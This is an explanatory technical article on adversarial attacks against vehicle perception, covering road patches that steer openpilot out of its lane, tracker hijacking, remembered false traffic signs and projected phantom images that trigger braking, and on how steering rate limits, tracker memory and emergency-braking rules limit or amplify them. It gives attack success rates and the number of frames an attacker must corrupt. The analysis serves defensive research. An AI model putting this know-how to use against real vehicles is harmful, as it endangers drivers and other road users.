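If the steering rate limit was what slowed the attack on the recorded drives, halving it would have raised the attack's average time to success only from about 0.9 seconds to about 1.1. At 65 mph the 36-metre patch stays in view for almost 1.5 seconds, so the average attack would still have had time to succeed.

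These are calculations. Sato and colleagues never reran the attack with a different limit, and they didn't test their claim that one frame could be enough without any limit. A rerun would be easy, since the limit is a single number in software that anyone can download, and it would show how much of the delay comes from the limit and how much from the rest of the system.

### Ten trials in a real car

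For the road test, Sato and colleagues installed openpilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove at about 28 mph along a dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. They replaced the lane detector's output with a sequence they had recorded in the simulator at the same speed, rather than sticking a patch to the road.

The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the attack, five times with its front and five times with its side. It touched none of them in ten trials without the attack. The lane departure warning stayed silent because it used the same lane detector as lane centering. The forward collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brakes never came on.

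These trials replaced the lane detector's output, so they tested everything downstream of it, including the rate limits and the Camry's own steering unit. They are good evidence that a real car's limits do not stop a sustained attack, though the limit in force was probably the torque limit and not 0.25 degrees per command, because openpilot steers most Toyotas by torque. They did not test whether a printed pattern can fool a moving camera for long enough. The miniature test used a real camera and a real print but did not include the car's motion. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the whole attack at once on a real road, for safety reasons and because they had no access to a private track.

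In one study, 100 people looked at still images of the approach to a patch on a local road and said whether they would take the wheel. Fewer than 25 percent said they would do so before the attack took effect, even with the most conspicuous pattern. For the two fainter patterns, the answers 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane were about the same as for a plain, clean patch. The study excluded anyone who wanted to take over on the normal road, so it probably overstates how relaxed drivers are in general. People may also react differently in a moving car than when looking at still images.

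Sato and colleagues also tested five simple image filters. At settings that didn't harm normal driving, 99 to 100 percent of attacks still succeeded. Stronger settings stopped more attacks but made openpilot worse at ordinary driving. At one such setting, a filter that reduces the number of colours in the image let openpilot resist 46 percent of attacks but made it fail on 10 percent of normal drives, according to the researchers' presentation slides. By July 2021 they had told 13 companies that develop lane-centering systems about the attack, and ten had replied and begun to investigate.

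The researchers attacked three versions of openpilot's lane detector, the newest from December 2019, and succeeded in at least 90 percent of scenarios against each. comma has since replaced both the lane detector and the controller that followed it, so these success rates don't carry over to current versions. Only a new experiment could show how long a pattern on the road would fool them. The steering calculations still apply to any car with the same limit.

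### Four lane detectors behind the same controller

If a rate limit forces an attacker to corrupt many frames, its value depends on how hard that is, and the difficulty varies a great deal between lane detectors. Sato and Chen attacked four published models in 40 highway scenarios each, connecting every model to the same simulated car and the steering control of openpilot 0.7.0.

The models represent lanes differently. SCNN labels every pixel as lane line or background. UltraFast looks for one lane-line position in each row of the image. PolyLaneNet fits a smooth curve, and LaneATT adjusts straight candidate lines. Sato and Chen used three attacks: a road patch designed with full access to the model, and a road patch and a painted line designed without that access. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the car left its lane in the direction the attacker wanted.

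| Model | Accuracy on normal images | Patch, full access | Patch, no access | Painted line | Off course without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 78% | 53% | 90% | 20% |
| SCNN | 89% | 78% | 43% | 58% | 30% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 75% | 50% | 83% | 25% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 48% | 25% | 30% | 5% |

The least accurate model on the standard test was the hardest to steer off course. Sato and Chen attribute this to the test, which counts a point on a detected lane line as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of its true position. A car can stay in its lane using lines that are 25 pixels off but parallel to the real ones, even though the test counts them as wrong. Lines that gradually bend away from the real ones may score well but still lead the car out of its lane.

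PolyLaneNet is easier to fool than its own result suggests. Painted lines designed to fool it moved the car out of its lane, in either direction, in 48 percent of scenarios, but lines designed to fool LaneATT did so in 90 percent when Sato and Chen tried them on PolyLaneNet. The search for an attack on PolyLaneNet had therefore missed more effective ones. The model is also biased towards straight lines, which helps on a highway and would presumably hurt on a winding road.

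The last column shows that, even without an attack, three of the models strayed more than 0.735 metres from the human driver's path in at least a fifth of the scenarios. Sato and Chen measured each attack against the same model's path without it, which removes much of this error from the results, but a system that drives this poorly may still be easier to disturb than a commercial one.

### Stickers in front of a Tesla

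The best-known test on a commercial car came earlier, in 2019. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* describes the test, which used Autopilot version 18.6.1. Sophos reported that the car steered towards the oncoming lane after the researchers placed three stickers on the road. The researchers had also broken into the car's computer for other experiments, but the lane attack didn't require that access.

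Sato and colleagues report that the stickers, placed where the road had no lane lines, were less than 5 metres long in total. That is short for an attack that has to last many frames, but nothing else on the road conflicted with the false lane. Where real lane lines were present, even a 12-metre painted line defeated openpilot in only 2.5 percent of scenarios. The comparison is rough because the two systems differ, but it suggests that real lane lines make a false lane much harder to sustain.

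A rate limit would be of little use in Tencent's scenario, because a car can drift into the oncoming lane along a gentle curve that takes less steering than an ordinary bend.

Tesla replied that the attack was not realistic and that drivers should be ready to take over if the car fails to recognise lanes, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. MIT Technology Review reported that Tesla had fixed a separate flaw that let the researchers take over the steering directly. Relying on the driver is more reasonable when a car drifts slowly than when it leaves its lane in 0.9 seconds, provided the driver is watching. Jing, Tang and colleagues, from Tencent and several universities, later tested the idea more systematically on a Model S. They found in *Too Good to Be Safe* that very unobtrusive markings could make the car detect a lane that wasn't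 there and follow it.

### End-to-end driving models in 2025 and 2026

More recent attacks target end-to-end driving models, in which one network turns camera images into a planned path or directly into steering and braking. Several of the studies run in closed loop, so the model's outputs move a simulated car and change the next image the model receives. Closed-loop tests are needed to study persistence because a pattern that causes errors on recorded images may stop working once the car starts to move.

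*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three driving systems in CARLA, a city-driving simulator. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three, but those designed to steer it failed at first, even though they changed the network's planned direction. Two of the systems, TCP and NEAT, compare this direction with the next GPS point on the route. If the two differ too much, the system ignores the network and steers towards the GPS point.

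The researchers then switched the rule off and reran the attack. The car now left its lane with TCP but still stayed in it with NEAT, probably because the controller that converts the path into steering smoothed out the error. Wong and colleagues estimate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 percent of the simulated town.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to repeating an attack with the steering limit removed, but its safeguard works differently. A rate limit only slows the car's steering towards a false path, whereas the GPS rule can reject the path for as long as the pattern stays in view. The test covered only two locations, and the attacker couldn't interfere with the GPS signal. The rule also needs the car's position to be accurate enough to tell a correct path from a false one.

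*AD$^2$* (2026) reports that corrupting intermittent frames was enough to make driving significantly worse in closed-loop tests in CARLA. This seems to conflict with the idea that corrupted frames must be consecutive, but the conflict is probably smaller than it looks. Driving can get worse without the car leaving its lane, for example through needless braking. Systems in CARLA also choose a new steering value at each time step, and Wong and colleagues mention no cap on the change. Without a cap, a single bad frame can turn the wheels much further, which leaves more to correct during the clean frames between bad ones.

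Two other studies from 2026 provide less evidence about persistence. *UniAda* (2026) describes one faint disturbance that works on any image, so an attacker could apply it to every frame. In three driving models, it produced steering errors 2.9 to 8.6 degrees larger than an earlier method did. But these errors were measured in the model's output, before any limit applies, and the attacker would need access to the camera's image data. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on several newer planners. The patches barely affected one of them, GTRS-Dense, whose driving score fell by at most 3.3 percent, but the same planner did badly when the attack could alter the whole image. The benchmark, NAVSIM, scores a path planned from recorded images and doesn't supply new images as the car moves, so the results don't show whether the effect would last.

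*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest-lasting attack, an attempt to take a car to the wrong destination. A second car drives about 12 metres ahead, tracks the victim with a rear camera, and changes the picture on a screen on its back whenever the victim drifts from the attacker's chosen route. The driving is meant to stay smooth and legal so that passengers don't notice. At red lights, the screen goes blank and the victim stops normally.

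In CARLA, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each of two driving models, SimLingo and TCP. The success rate fell as routes became longer. The attacker diverted SimLingo on 12 of the 13 routes with one intersection and TCP on all 13, but diverted each model on only 10 of the 13 routes with three intersections. Some failures came from simulator crashes or from traffic that separated the two cars, so not all of them are evidence that the models can withstand the attack.

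The victim's steering moved in the intended direction after only about three quarters of the picture changes. A patch glued to the road would fail if it missed that often, but an attacker using the car in front can see when a picture isn't working and show another one. The attacker therefore doesn't need to predict how the victim will move, which was the main difficulty for Sato and colleagues.

TCP is also the system that resisted Wong and colleagues' steering patches until the team switched off its GPS rule. Sun and colleagues say they used TCP's default settings, so it is unclear why the outcomes differ. The screen's ability to correct itself may explain part of the difference, and the two teams may have used versions of TCP with different rules.

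Sun and colleagues report that the attack also worked indoors on a small model car, with a phone as the screen. Those conditions are very different from a full-size car in traffic, and the attacker has to stay directly in front of the victim for the whole trip. However, a rate limit would do almost nothing to prevent the attack, because the attacker only induces turns that the car makes on any normal drive.

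## When perception memory prolongs a single bad frame

A patch on the road corrupts the camera's input for as long as it stays in view (persistent input). Software can also prolong an error, because many perception systems store estimates and reuse them in later frames. A car may then keep acting on a false estimate after its camera images have returned to normal (persistent belief).

The earlier result of about a millimetre for one corrupted frame depends on the next clean frame restoring a correct steering request. If a stored error keeps the request wrong for a second, the steering can keep turning throughout, even if the attacker corrupted only one frame.

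Experiments often mix the effects of tracker memory and persistent bad input. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) concerns a static camouflage pattern that creates a false trajectory as the viewpoint changes. A tracker may store the false movement, but the pattern also corrupts the input in every frame, so the error is at least partly due to persistent input.

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports that a patch caused driving models that process images and text together to fail for 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average. On highways, a model with a memory bank failed for 7.8 frames and one that processes each frame separately failed for 6.9. That difference is smaller than the variation between trials, so most of the persistence probably came from the patch rather than the memory bank. A more direct test of memory's effect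 would corrupt one frame, show only clean frames afterwards, and measure how long the output stays wrong.

### One false position in a Kalman filter

An object tracker links detections of the same object across frames and estimates how the object is moving. Most trackers in driving systems use a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's next position and compares the prediction with the new detection. The filter then corrects each estimate by a fraction of the difference, set by that estimate's gain.

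Let $x$ be the estimated position, $v$ the estimated velocity, $T$ the time between frames and $z$ the new detection. Each frame, the filter computes

$$\hat{x} = x + vT, \qquad r = z - \hat{x},$$

$$x \leftarrow \hat{x} + \alpha r, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \frac{\beta}{T}\,r.$$

Suppose a filter gives new detections a lot of weight, with gains $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and frames arrive every 0.05 seconds. Another car is driving steadily in the next lane, and one corrupted frame places it 0.3 metres too close to the automated car's lane. The filter shifts its position estimate by 0.225 metres and its velocity estimate by 3 metres per second towards that lane, so the other car appears to be cutting in.

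The next image is clean, but the filter now predicts a position 0.375 metres off. Whether it recovers depends on how close a detection must be for the tracker to match it to an existing track. If the tracker accepts detections within 0.5 metres, the clean detection corrects the estimate. If it accepts only those within 0.35 metres, it treats the real car as a new object, and the old track continues uncorrected at 3 metres per second.

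| Frames after the corrupted one | Position error, detections match | Velocity error, detections match | Position error, no match | Velocity error, no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 m | 3.0 m/s | 0.23 m | 3.0 m/s |
| 1 | 0.09 m | −0.8 m/s | 0.38 m | 3.0 m/s |
| 2 | 0.01 m | −1.3 m/s | 0.53 m | 3.0 m/s |
| 5 | −0.01 m | 0.0 m/s | 0.98 m | 3.0 m/s |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 m | 3.0 m/s |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 6.2 m | 3.0 m/s |

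The filter's memory alone is therefore fairly harmless in this example. The error lasts because the matching step prevents the filter from using the clean detections that would correct it.

The gains determine whether one false detection can break the match. If the false detection is a distance $d$ from the prediction, the next prediction is off by $(\alpha + \beta)d$. The false detection must lie within the matching distance, so one frame can break the match only if $\alpha + \beta$ is greater than 1. With gains of 0.36 and 0.08, the next prediction would be 13 centimetres off and the match would hold. This assumes that the tracker had the car's velocity right beforehand.

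If both cars are 1.8 metres wide and centred in 3.6-metre lanes, the false track enters the automated car's lane about 0.2 seconds after the corrupted frame and is still partly in it when the tracker deletes the track after two seconds. A car that braked at comma's limit of 3.5 m/s² for as long as the false track was in its lane would lose about 14 mph.

### How much steering builds up

With a control cycle of 10 milliseconds, a false estimate that lasts two seconds affects 200 commands. The table shows the largest steering change that openpilot's limit of 0.25 degrees per command would allow over two seconds and over shorter periods. The last column assumes that the RAV4 from the earlier calculations is travelling at 45 mph and recovers as fast as the limit permits once the false estimate ends.

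| Source of the error | Time the request stays wrong | Control cycles | Steering-wheel angle | Peak lateral deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame, no memory | 0.05 s | 5 | 1.25° | 1 mm |
| The Kalman filter above, until it settles | 0.3 s | 30 | 7.5° | 21 cm |
| A buffer that holds the last eight frames | 0.4 s | 40 | 10° | 49 cm |
| An unmatched track, deleted after two seconds | 2 s | 200 | 50° | Leaves its lane after about 1 s |

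These are upper limits, because they assume that the false estimate keeps increasing the steering command in the same direction throughout. The error in the Kalman filter changes sign after a few frames, so its real effect would be smaller. A basic lane-centering system also would not steer in response to a car in the next lane, though a system that swerves around obstacles might.

Memory also reduces the number of frames an attacker must corrupt. At 45 mph without memory, ten corrupted frames are enough to send the RAV4 over a highway lane line, even with the best possible recovery. If each error lingers for another seven frames, three are enough. The rate limit still slows the steering as designed, but the ten-frame figure no longer measures how hard the attack is.

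### Hijacking a tracker

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) were the first to attack detection and tracking together in this way, and they call the attack tracker hijacking in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. In the first frame of the attack, a patch on a car makes the detector miss the car's real position and report a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track and gives it a false velocity. After that, the attacker only has to hide the real car until the track has drifted too far away to match it.

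The tracker in their main experiments started a new track after detecting an object in 6 consecutive frames, and deleted a track after 60 frames without a match. At 30 frames per second, a hijacked track therefore lasts for two seconds, while the real car has no track for 0.2 seconds. A parked car can appear to pull out and trigger an emergency stop, or a car ahead can appear to leave the lane.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 recorded clips, half for each scenario. It needed to corrupt two to three consecutive frames on average, and almost always succeeded with three. With one frame, it succeeded on ten clips (50 percent) at one noise setting and six (30 percent) at another. The lower rate came from the setting that gives detections more weight, which is the opposite of what the simple filter above would suggest, but with so few clips the difference may be due to chance.

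In the experiments, an attack counted as successful if the detection of the real car no longer matched any existing track when the attack stopped. The experiments used edited video and did not measure how an autonomous vehicle would respond.

*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the attack to the physical world, using a patch on the back of a car. In tests on recorded video with four detectors and four trackers, it succeeded 98.1 percent of the time and needed 2.8 frames on average when it worked. The 2019 attack was about a quarter as successful in the same tests, so its earlier near-perfect results evidently depended on the original set-up. The tracker from Baidu's Apollo was the hardest to hijack, but the new attack succeeded against it in 96.9 percent of cases, using 3.2 frames on average.

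With a real vehicle and a printed patch, 77.5 percent of attacks succeeded. In a simulator running Apollo, 81.3 percent of attacks caused a collision or a needless emergency stop. These results make the threat more credible than the edited video alone did. The attacker still needs full knowledge of the detector, but not of the tracker.

The same memory protects the car against simpler attacks. An attacker who hides a real car from the detector has to succeed for 60 frames in a row before the tracker drops it. Jia and colleagues reproduced such an attack, and it succeeded at most about 25 percent of the time when it fooled the detector for fewer than 60 consecutive frames.

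If unmatched tracks were deleted after 5 frames instead of 60, a false track would last only 0.17 seconds, enough for about 4 degrees of steering under openpilot's limit. But hiding a real car for five frames would then delete its track too. Requiring more frames before starting a track filters out brief false detections, but it also leaves a real car missing for longer after a hijacking.

### Signs that stay in memory

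Some cars keep a detected traffic sign in memory for much longer than trackers keep a detected car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past where the sign had been.

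In every trial, three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds. They displayed a stop sign until they had passed its position, and displayed a speed limit only once they reached the sign. The fourth car, which the researchers could test only with stop signs, dropped the sign from memory in every trial.

This is strong evidence that the software retains a detection, because the sign was gone for up to a minute. But it doesn't establish that a single frame is enough to produce one. The shortest display lasted a second, or 20 frames at 20 Hz, and nobody outside the manufacturers knows how many of those frames the software needed.

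Memory makes a real sign harder to hide and a false one easier to plant. To hide a sign, an attacker must prevent the car from detecting it at every point on the approach. To plant a false sign, it is enough to succeed once. If a car has $m$ separate chances to store a sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability $f$, then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = f^m, \qquad P_{\text{plant}} = 1-(1-f)^m.$$

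If an attacker has five chances, each with a 50 percent success rate, hiding an object works 3 percent of the time and planting one works 97 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues used a version of this formula to reassess three published hiding attacks when the attacker knows the detector. The average success rates fell from 57 to 7 percent for the first attack, from 87 to 45 percent for the second, and from 48 to 5 percent for the third.

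On the commercial cars, hiding attacks worked in only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 52 percent for attacks transferred from one model to another. Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the difference. It can't be the whole explanation, because both successful attacks were against a car that remembers signs, and no attack worked on the car that forgets them. The tests also took place at 5 mph, which gave each car far more time to detect the sign than it would have in traffic. The researchers did not try to plant false signs in these cars, so the evidence that planting has an advantage over hiding comes from their model and from tests on research detectors.

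A rate limit offers almost no protection against a remembered false sign. If a car on a 65 mph highway obeyed a planted 25 mph sign, braking at 3.5 m/s² would slow it to 25 mph in about five seconds. A tighter limit would make the slowdown gentler, but the car would still end up 40 mph slower than the traffic around it.

### Networks that reuse their own features

openpilot's old lane detector was a recurrent neural network, which takes some of its own earlier results as input. It passed 512 numbers from each frame to the next. Sato and colleagues argue that such memory would not by itself stop a single-frame attack, and that attackers need many frames because of the steering limit.

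That argument about memory as a defence doesn't establish whether the 512 numbers from one corrupted frame would also distort the lanes in the clean frames that follow. Sato and colleagues compared two types of recurrent network, one of which uses gates to retain information for longer. Their road patch defeated both in every scenario, in 0.89 seconds for the gated network and 0.92 seconds for the simpler one. But the patch stayed in view, so the comparison provides little evidence of how quickly either network recovers.

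Better evidence comes from robot control. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents that use recurrent networks to predict the results of their actions. They tested the agents on 20 simulated tasks, corrupting every frame, half of the sequence, or only occasional frames. Early or frequent corruption was especially harmful, which suggests that errors in the stored state can outlast the attack. None of the tasks involved driving, so the results don't apply directly to cars, but the mechanism probably does.

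A fixed-length memory buffer should discard a bad frame sooner. In *See No Evil*, Bouzidi, Liu and Al Faruque (2025) studied trackers that follow objects matching a written description, such as "red moving cars". One tracker stores features from several past frames and uses them all to process each new frame. If the buffer holds $T$ frames, a corrupted entry can influence the next $T-1$ frames before it drops out. The effect could last longer, because the tracker computes each new entry partly from the old ones.

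In principle, a buffer could also help against a brief attack. In an eight-frame buffer, seven clean entries may outweigh a single false one. A tracker that uses only the previous frame has no older frames to offset a false one. But an attacker who can sustain the corruption eventually fills the buffer with false entries. Bouzidi and colleagues note that these networks, unlike Kalman filters, keep no explicit estimate of their uncertainty, which makes a corrupted history harder to detect.

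### Plans that outlast the frame

A planner can also carry an error forward. Sato and colleagues found that openpilot's old controller started each calculation from the previous frame's solution. This saves time, because the best steering rarely changes much in 50 milliseconds. The starting point usually makes no difference if the calculation runs until it finds the best solution for the new frame, but if it stops early to meet a deadline, the result may still contain part of the old plan.

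A planner designed to stay close to its previous path poses a greater risk. Suppose it runs ten times a second and, to keep the ride smooth, forms each new path from 80 percent of the old one and 20 percent of the latest calculation. After one corrupted calculation, 11 percent of the initial error remains a second later. A planner that keeps following its last path when it can't find a new one would retain the whole error until it found one. It is unclear how much this matters in commercial cars, since manufacturers rarely publish such details.

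### Why smoothing can help or harm

Smoothing makes an isolated error smaller but longer. With a rate limit downstream, a longer error can be worse than a larger one. For example, a system might compute its steering request each frame as 80 percent of the previous request plus 20 percent of the new one. The table shows how far the steering wheel turns after one corrupted frame under openpilot's limit.

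| Angle requested in the corrupted frame | Peak steering angle without smoothing | Peak steering angle with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 1.25° | 0.4° |
| 8° | 1.25° | 1.3° |
| 24.5° | 1.25° | 3.1° |
| 90° | 1.25° | 6.25° |

Smoothing helps with the 2-degree error because the smoothed request is too small to reach the rate limit. With the 90-degree error, the smoothed request starts at 18 degrees and takes several frames to fade, so the steering keeps turning at the limit for five frames instead of one. Smoothing starts to make things worse at an error of just under 8 degrees, and the road patch in the miniature test produced requests three times that size.

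Perception memory handles small random errors and brief gaps in detection well, and these are the problems engineers usually design it for. But it works badly when one frame can change the stored estimate greatly and clean frames can correct it only slowly or not at all.

A designer can reduce this problem by capping how much one frame can change the request, then smoothing the result. With a cap of 5 degrees, the 90-degree error would turn the steering wheel by only 1 degree. But the car would respond more slowly to a real change, such as a sharp bend that comes into view late, and the cap would not stop an attacker who could corrupt many frames in a row.

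## Braking limits and false emergency stops

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car when it catches up with traffic, so it can brake gently. Automatic emergency braking uses the same brakes but acts when a collision is close, so it has to brake hard within a fraction of a second. A rate limit that suits cruise control would make emergency braking nearly useless.

### How hard cruise control may brake

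ISO 15622 is the international standard for adaptive cruise control. Above 20 m/s (45 mph), it limits deceleration to 3.5 m/s², averaged over two seconds, and jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds) to 2.5 m/s³, averaged over one second. Below 5 m/s (11 mph), the limits rise to 5 m/s² and 5 m/s³. Between those speeds, they change gradually.

The current edition, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), absorbed ISO 22179, an older standard for stop-and-go traffic. ISO says a new edition is in draft. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) explains that openpilot's cap of 3.5 m/s² is a more conservative design based on ISO 22179.

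Suppose one corrupted frame makes cruise control detect a car that isn't there, and the brakes increase deceleration at 5 m/s³. After 50 milliseconds, deceleration reaches 0.25 m/s² and the car has slowed by 0.006 m/s. It slows by the same amount again while the brakes release at the same rate. In total, the car slows by about 0.01 m/s, which no passenger would notice.

If the false car stays in view for one second, the deceleration reaches the 3.5 m/s² cap after 0.7 seconds, and the vehicle slows by about 2.3 m/s (5 mph) in total. The speed loss grows with the square of time until the deceleration reaches the cap, then linearly. An attacker therefore gains less from each extra frame than in steering, where the deviation grows with the cube of time.

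Like the UN steering limits, these averages allow a sudden jump. At highway speed, the deceleration could go straight to 2.5 m/s² without exceeding the limit on the one-second average. One corrupted frame would then slow the vehicle by 0.13 m/s, which is still harmless.

### Why emergency braking can't use the same limits

Let $v$ be the car's speed, $a$ the maximum deceleration and $j$ the jerk at which the brakes build up to it. The build-up takes $t_r = a/j$, and the car stops in

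$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{v\,t_r}{2} - \frac{a\,t_r^2}{24}.$$

The second term is the main drawback of building up braking slowly. The table compares cruise-control limits with hard braking that takes 0.3 seconds to reach 9 m/s², which is close to the most a dry road allows.

| Limits | Deceleration after one false frame | Speed lost in one second of false braking | Distance to stop from 45 mph |
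|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s² and 2.5 m/s³ (cruise control, highway) | 0.13 m/s² | 1.3 m/s | 72 m |
| 3.5 m/s² and 5 m/s³ | 0.25 m/s² | 2.3 m/s | 65 m |
| 9 m/s² and 30 m/s³ (emergency) | 1.5 m/s² | 7.7 m/s | 25 m |

Even if a car could brake at 9 m/s², building up to that deceleration at 5 m/s³ would add about 14 metres to the emergency stopping distance.

Regulators therefore set a minimum deceleration for emergency braking, while the cruise-control standard sets a maximum. UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and vans, requires the system to command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² once it detects an imminent collision.

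Chen and colleagues modelled a typical emergency-braking sequence to test how well it protects openpilot. Their system divides the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed to get the time to collision, then brakes in stages as that time falls below thresholds that depend on the car's own speed $v$. The distances below are for a car at 45 mph approaching a stopped one.

| Time to collision | At 45 mph | Distance to the stopped car | Braking |
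|---|---|---|---|
| Below $v/3.8$ | 5.3 s | 106 m | 90% |
| Below $v/5.8$ | 3.5 s | 70 m | 95% |
| Below $v/9.8$ | 2.1 s | 41 m | 100% |

This ramp is close to a step. A false obstacle would immediately trigger 90 percent braking, so the later stages do little to reduce the effect of a false alarm.

A false alarm is most dangerous when it causes prolonged braking. Suppose a car travelling at 65 mph brakes for no reason while another car follows one second behind, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the braking lasts one second, the 29-metre gap shrinks by about 7 metres before the second driver reacts. If the first car brakes to a standstill, the second hits it at a closing speed of about 30 mph, even if its driver brakes just as hard.

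### Confirmation, agreement and stages

An emergency-braking system can't limit how fast it brakes, so it needs a stricter test for when to start. One method is to wait until the obstacle appears in several frames in a row.

Suppose a detector reports a false obstacle in one frame out of a thousand, at random. At 20 frames per second, it produces 72 false obstacles an hour. If the system makes an emergency stop only after three in a row, false stops fall to about one in 14,000 hours. But this holds only if the errors are independent, and they often aren't. A metal plate that causes a false radar detection will usually cause another in the next sweep, and an attacker using a deceptive image can show it for longer.

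Waiting also delays braking for real obstacles. If a car begins braking $\tau$ seconds after the last moment at which it could have stopped in time, it hits the obstacle at

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2\,a\,v\,\tau}.$$

| Frames required | Delay | Distance covered at 45 mph | Impact speed, braking at 9 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 s | 1.0 m | 10 mph |
| 3 | 0.10 s | 2.0 m | 13 mph |
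| 5 | 0.20 s | 4.0 m | 19 mph |
| 10 | 0.45 s | 9.1 m | 29 mph |

Because of the square root, the first few frames of delay do the most harm. These figures apply when the car detects the obstacle at the last possible moment. If the obstacle is clearly visible from further away, the car can confirm it and still stop in time. A detector that misses one frame in ten fails a five-in-a-row test on its first attempt 41 percent of the time, so many systems would do better to require, say, four frames out of five.

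Another method is to require two sensors to agree before the car brakes. If a camera and a radar each independently miss 5 percent of real obstacles, a car that needs both reports to brake misses almost 10 percent. A car that brakes when either one reports an obstacle misses only 0.25 percent, but it also brakes for false alarms from either sensor.

Staged braking starts with a warning or partial braking and adds force as the evidence improves. If the first stage is gentle, this limits the harm from a brief error better than an immediate full stop does, but it lengthens the stopping distance when the obstacle is real.

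### Images that last a fraction of a second

In the best-known tests of these safeguards, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed cars and driver-assistance devices images of objects that weren't there, which they call phantoms (*Phantom of the ADAS*, 2020). When they projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X on cruise control, the car slowed from 18 to 14 mph.

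The researchers then measured how briefly a phantom could appear and still work. They projected stop signs onto a screen in front of the Tesla for between 41 milliseconds, one frame of the projector, and one second. According to Schneier's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots*, it took 0.42 seconds to fool the Tesla reliably and an eighth of a second to fool a Mobileye 630, an add-on device that warns the driver but cannot brake.

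In an earlier study, *MobilBye* (2019), a projection lasting 100 milliseconds fooled a Mobileye 630 PRO. Shorter projections failed, probably because of the camera's frame rate.

| Device | Duration | Frames at 20 Hz | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye 630 PRO (2019) | 0.1 s | 2 | Detected a false road sign |
| Mobileye 630 (2020) | 0.125 s | 2 or 3 | False alert |
| Tesla Model X (2020) | 0.42 s | 8 | Detected the sign reliably |

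The Tesla's longer time seems to come from confirming the sign over several frames, but the durations alone don't prove this. A detector that needs only one frame, but recognises the sign in only some frames, would also detect it more often when it stays up longer.

In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) describe the attack on a moving car. They hid a stop sign in nine consecutive frames of a McDonald's advertisement, for a total of half a second, and played it on a television in the middle of a campus road. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped. The project's website gives a duration of 125 milliseconds for a similar billboard test. Both figures could be right, since a sign that appears for less than 0.42 seconds may still work some of the time.

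A cap on jerk would have made this stop smoother but would not have prevented it. The car evidently braked in response to the sign, and it kept braking after the sign had gone.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected the phantom pedestrian because no solid object was there. Nassi and colleagues think it braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which a detection by the camera alone was enough to trigger braking. This is the either-sensor rule from the previous calculation. Requiring the sensors to agree would not have helped with the stop sign, because radar can't read signs.

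GhostBusters, a proposed defence, uses four small neural networks to assess an object's light, context, surface and apparent depth. It recognised 99.4 percent of the objects it was meant to detect, real or false, with no false positives on the test data. Because it works from the camera image, it could avoid much of the delay of waiting for more frames.

Researchers have since found ways to make such images last. *bAdvertisement* (2022) hides a phantom sign in a printed advertisement, so the attacker doesn't have to be present when a car passes. The print corrupts every frame in which it is visible, so requiring the sign to appear in several frames in a row is little help. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a projector kept false lane lines on a track throughout an attack window, though this affected steering, not braking.

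*PHANTOM* (2025) uses pictures that look three-dimensional from the approaching car's viewpoint. In simulation at 20 to 50 mph, the illusion worked every time in sunny and cloudy conditions when the car was 7 to 8 metres away. The paper reports that a car travelling at 50 mph has only 0.18 seconds to react, which forces hard braking and could cause a rear-end collision.

The short time also limits how much the car slows. Brakes that take 0.3 seconds to reach a deceleration of 9 m/s² would reduce its speed by only about 0.5 m/s in the 0.18 seconds before it drives over the picture. A rear-end collision is plausible only if the brakes stay on after the illusion has disappeared.

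### Tests for false braking

UN Regulation 152 requires manufacturers to show that their cars avoid braking when no collision is imminent. The first edition, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), took effect that January. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its test scenarios came from the regulation for heavy highway vehicles, and nobody had verified that they suited cars in town. In the heavy-vehicle test, the vehicle drives at 50 km/h between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart and must neither warn nor brake.

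Japan studied replacements, and a revised assessment took effect on 30 September 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*. The subject is still open. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists a paper on false activation that France submitted to the UN working party in September 2025. A separate 2026 proposal aims to keep drivers from switching off emergency braking unintentionally, by requiring two deliberate actions when turning off stability control also disables emergency braking.

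The American rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, dates from 2024 and has two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. The emergency braking system may not add 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) or more to the car's deceleration in either test.

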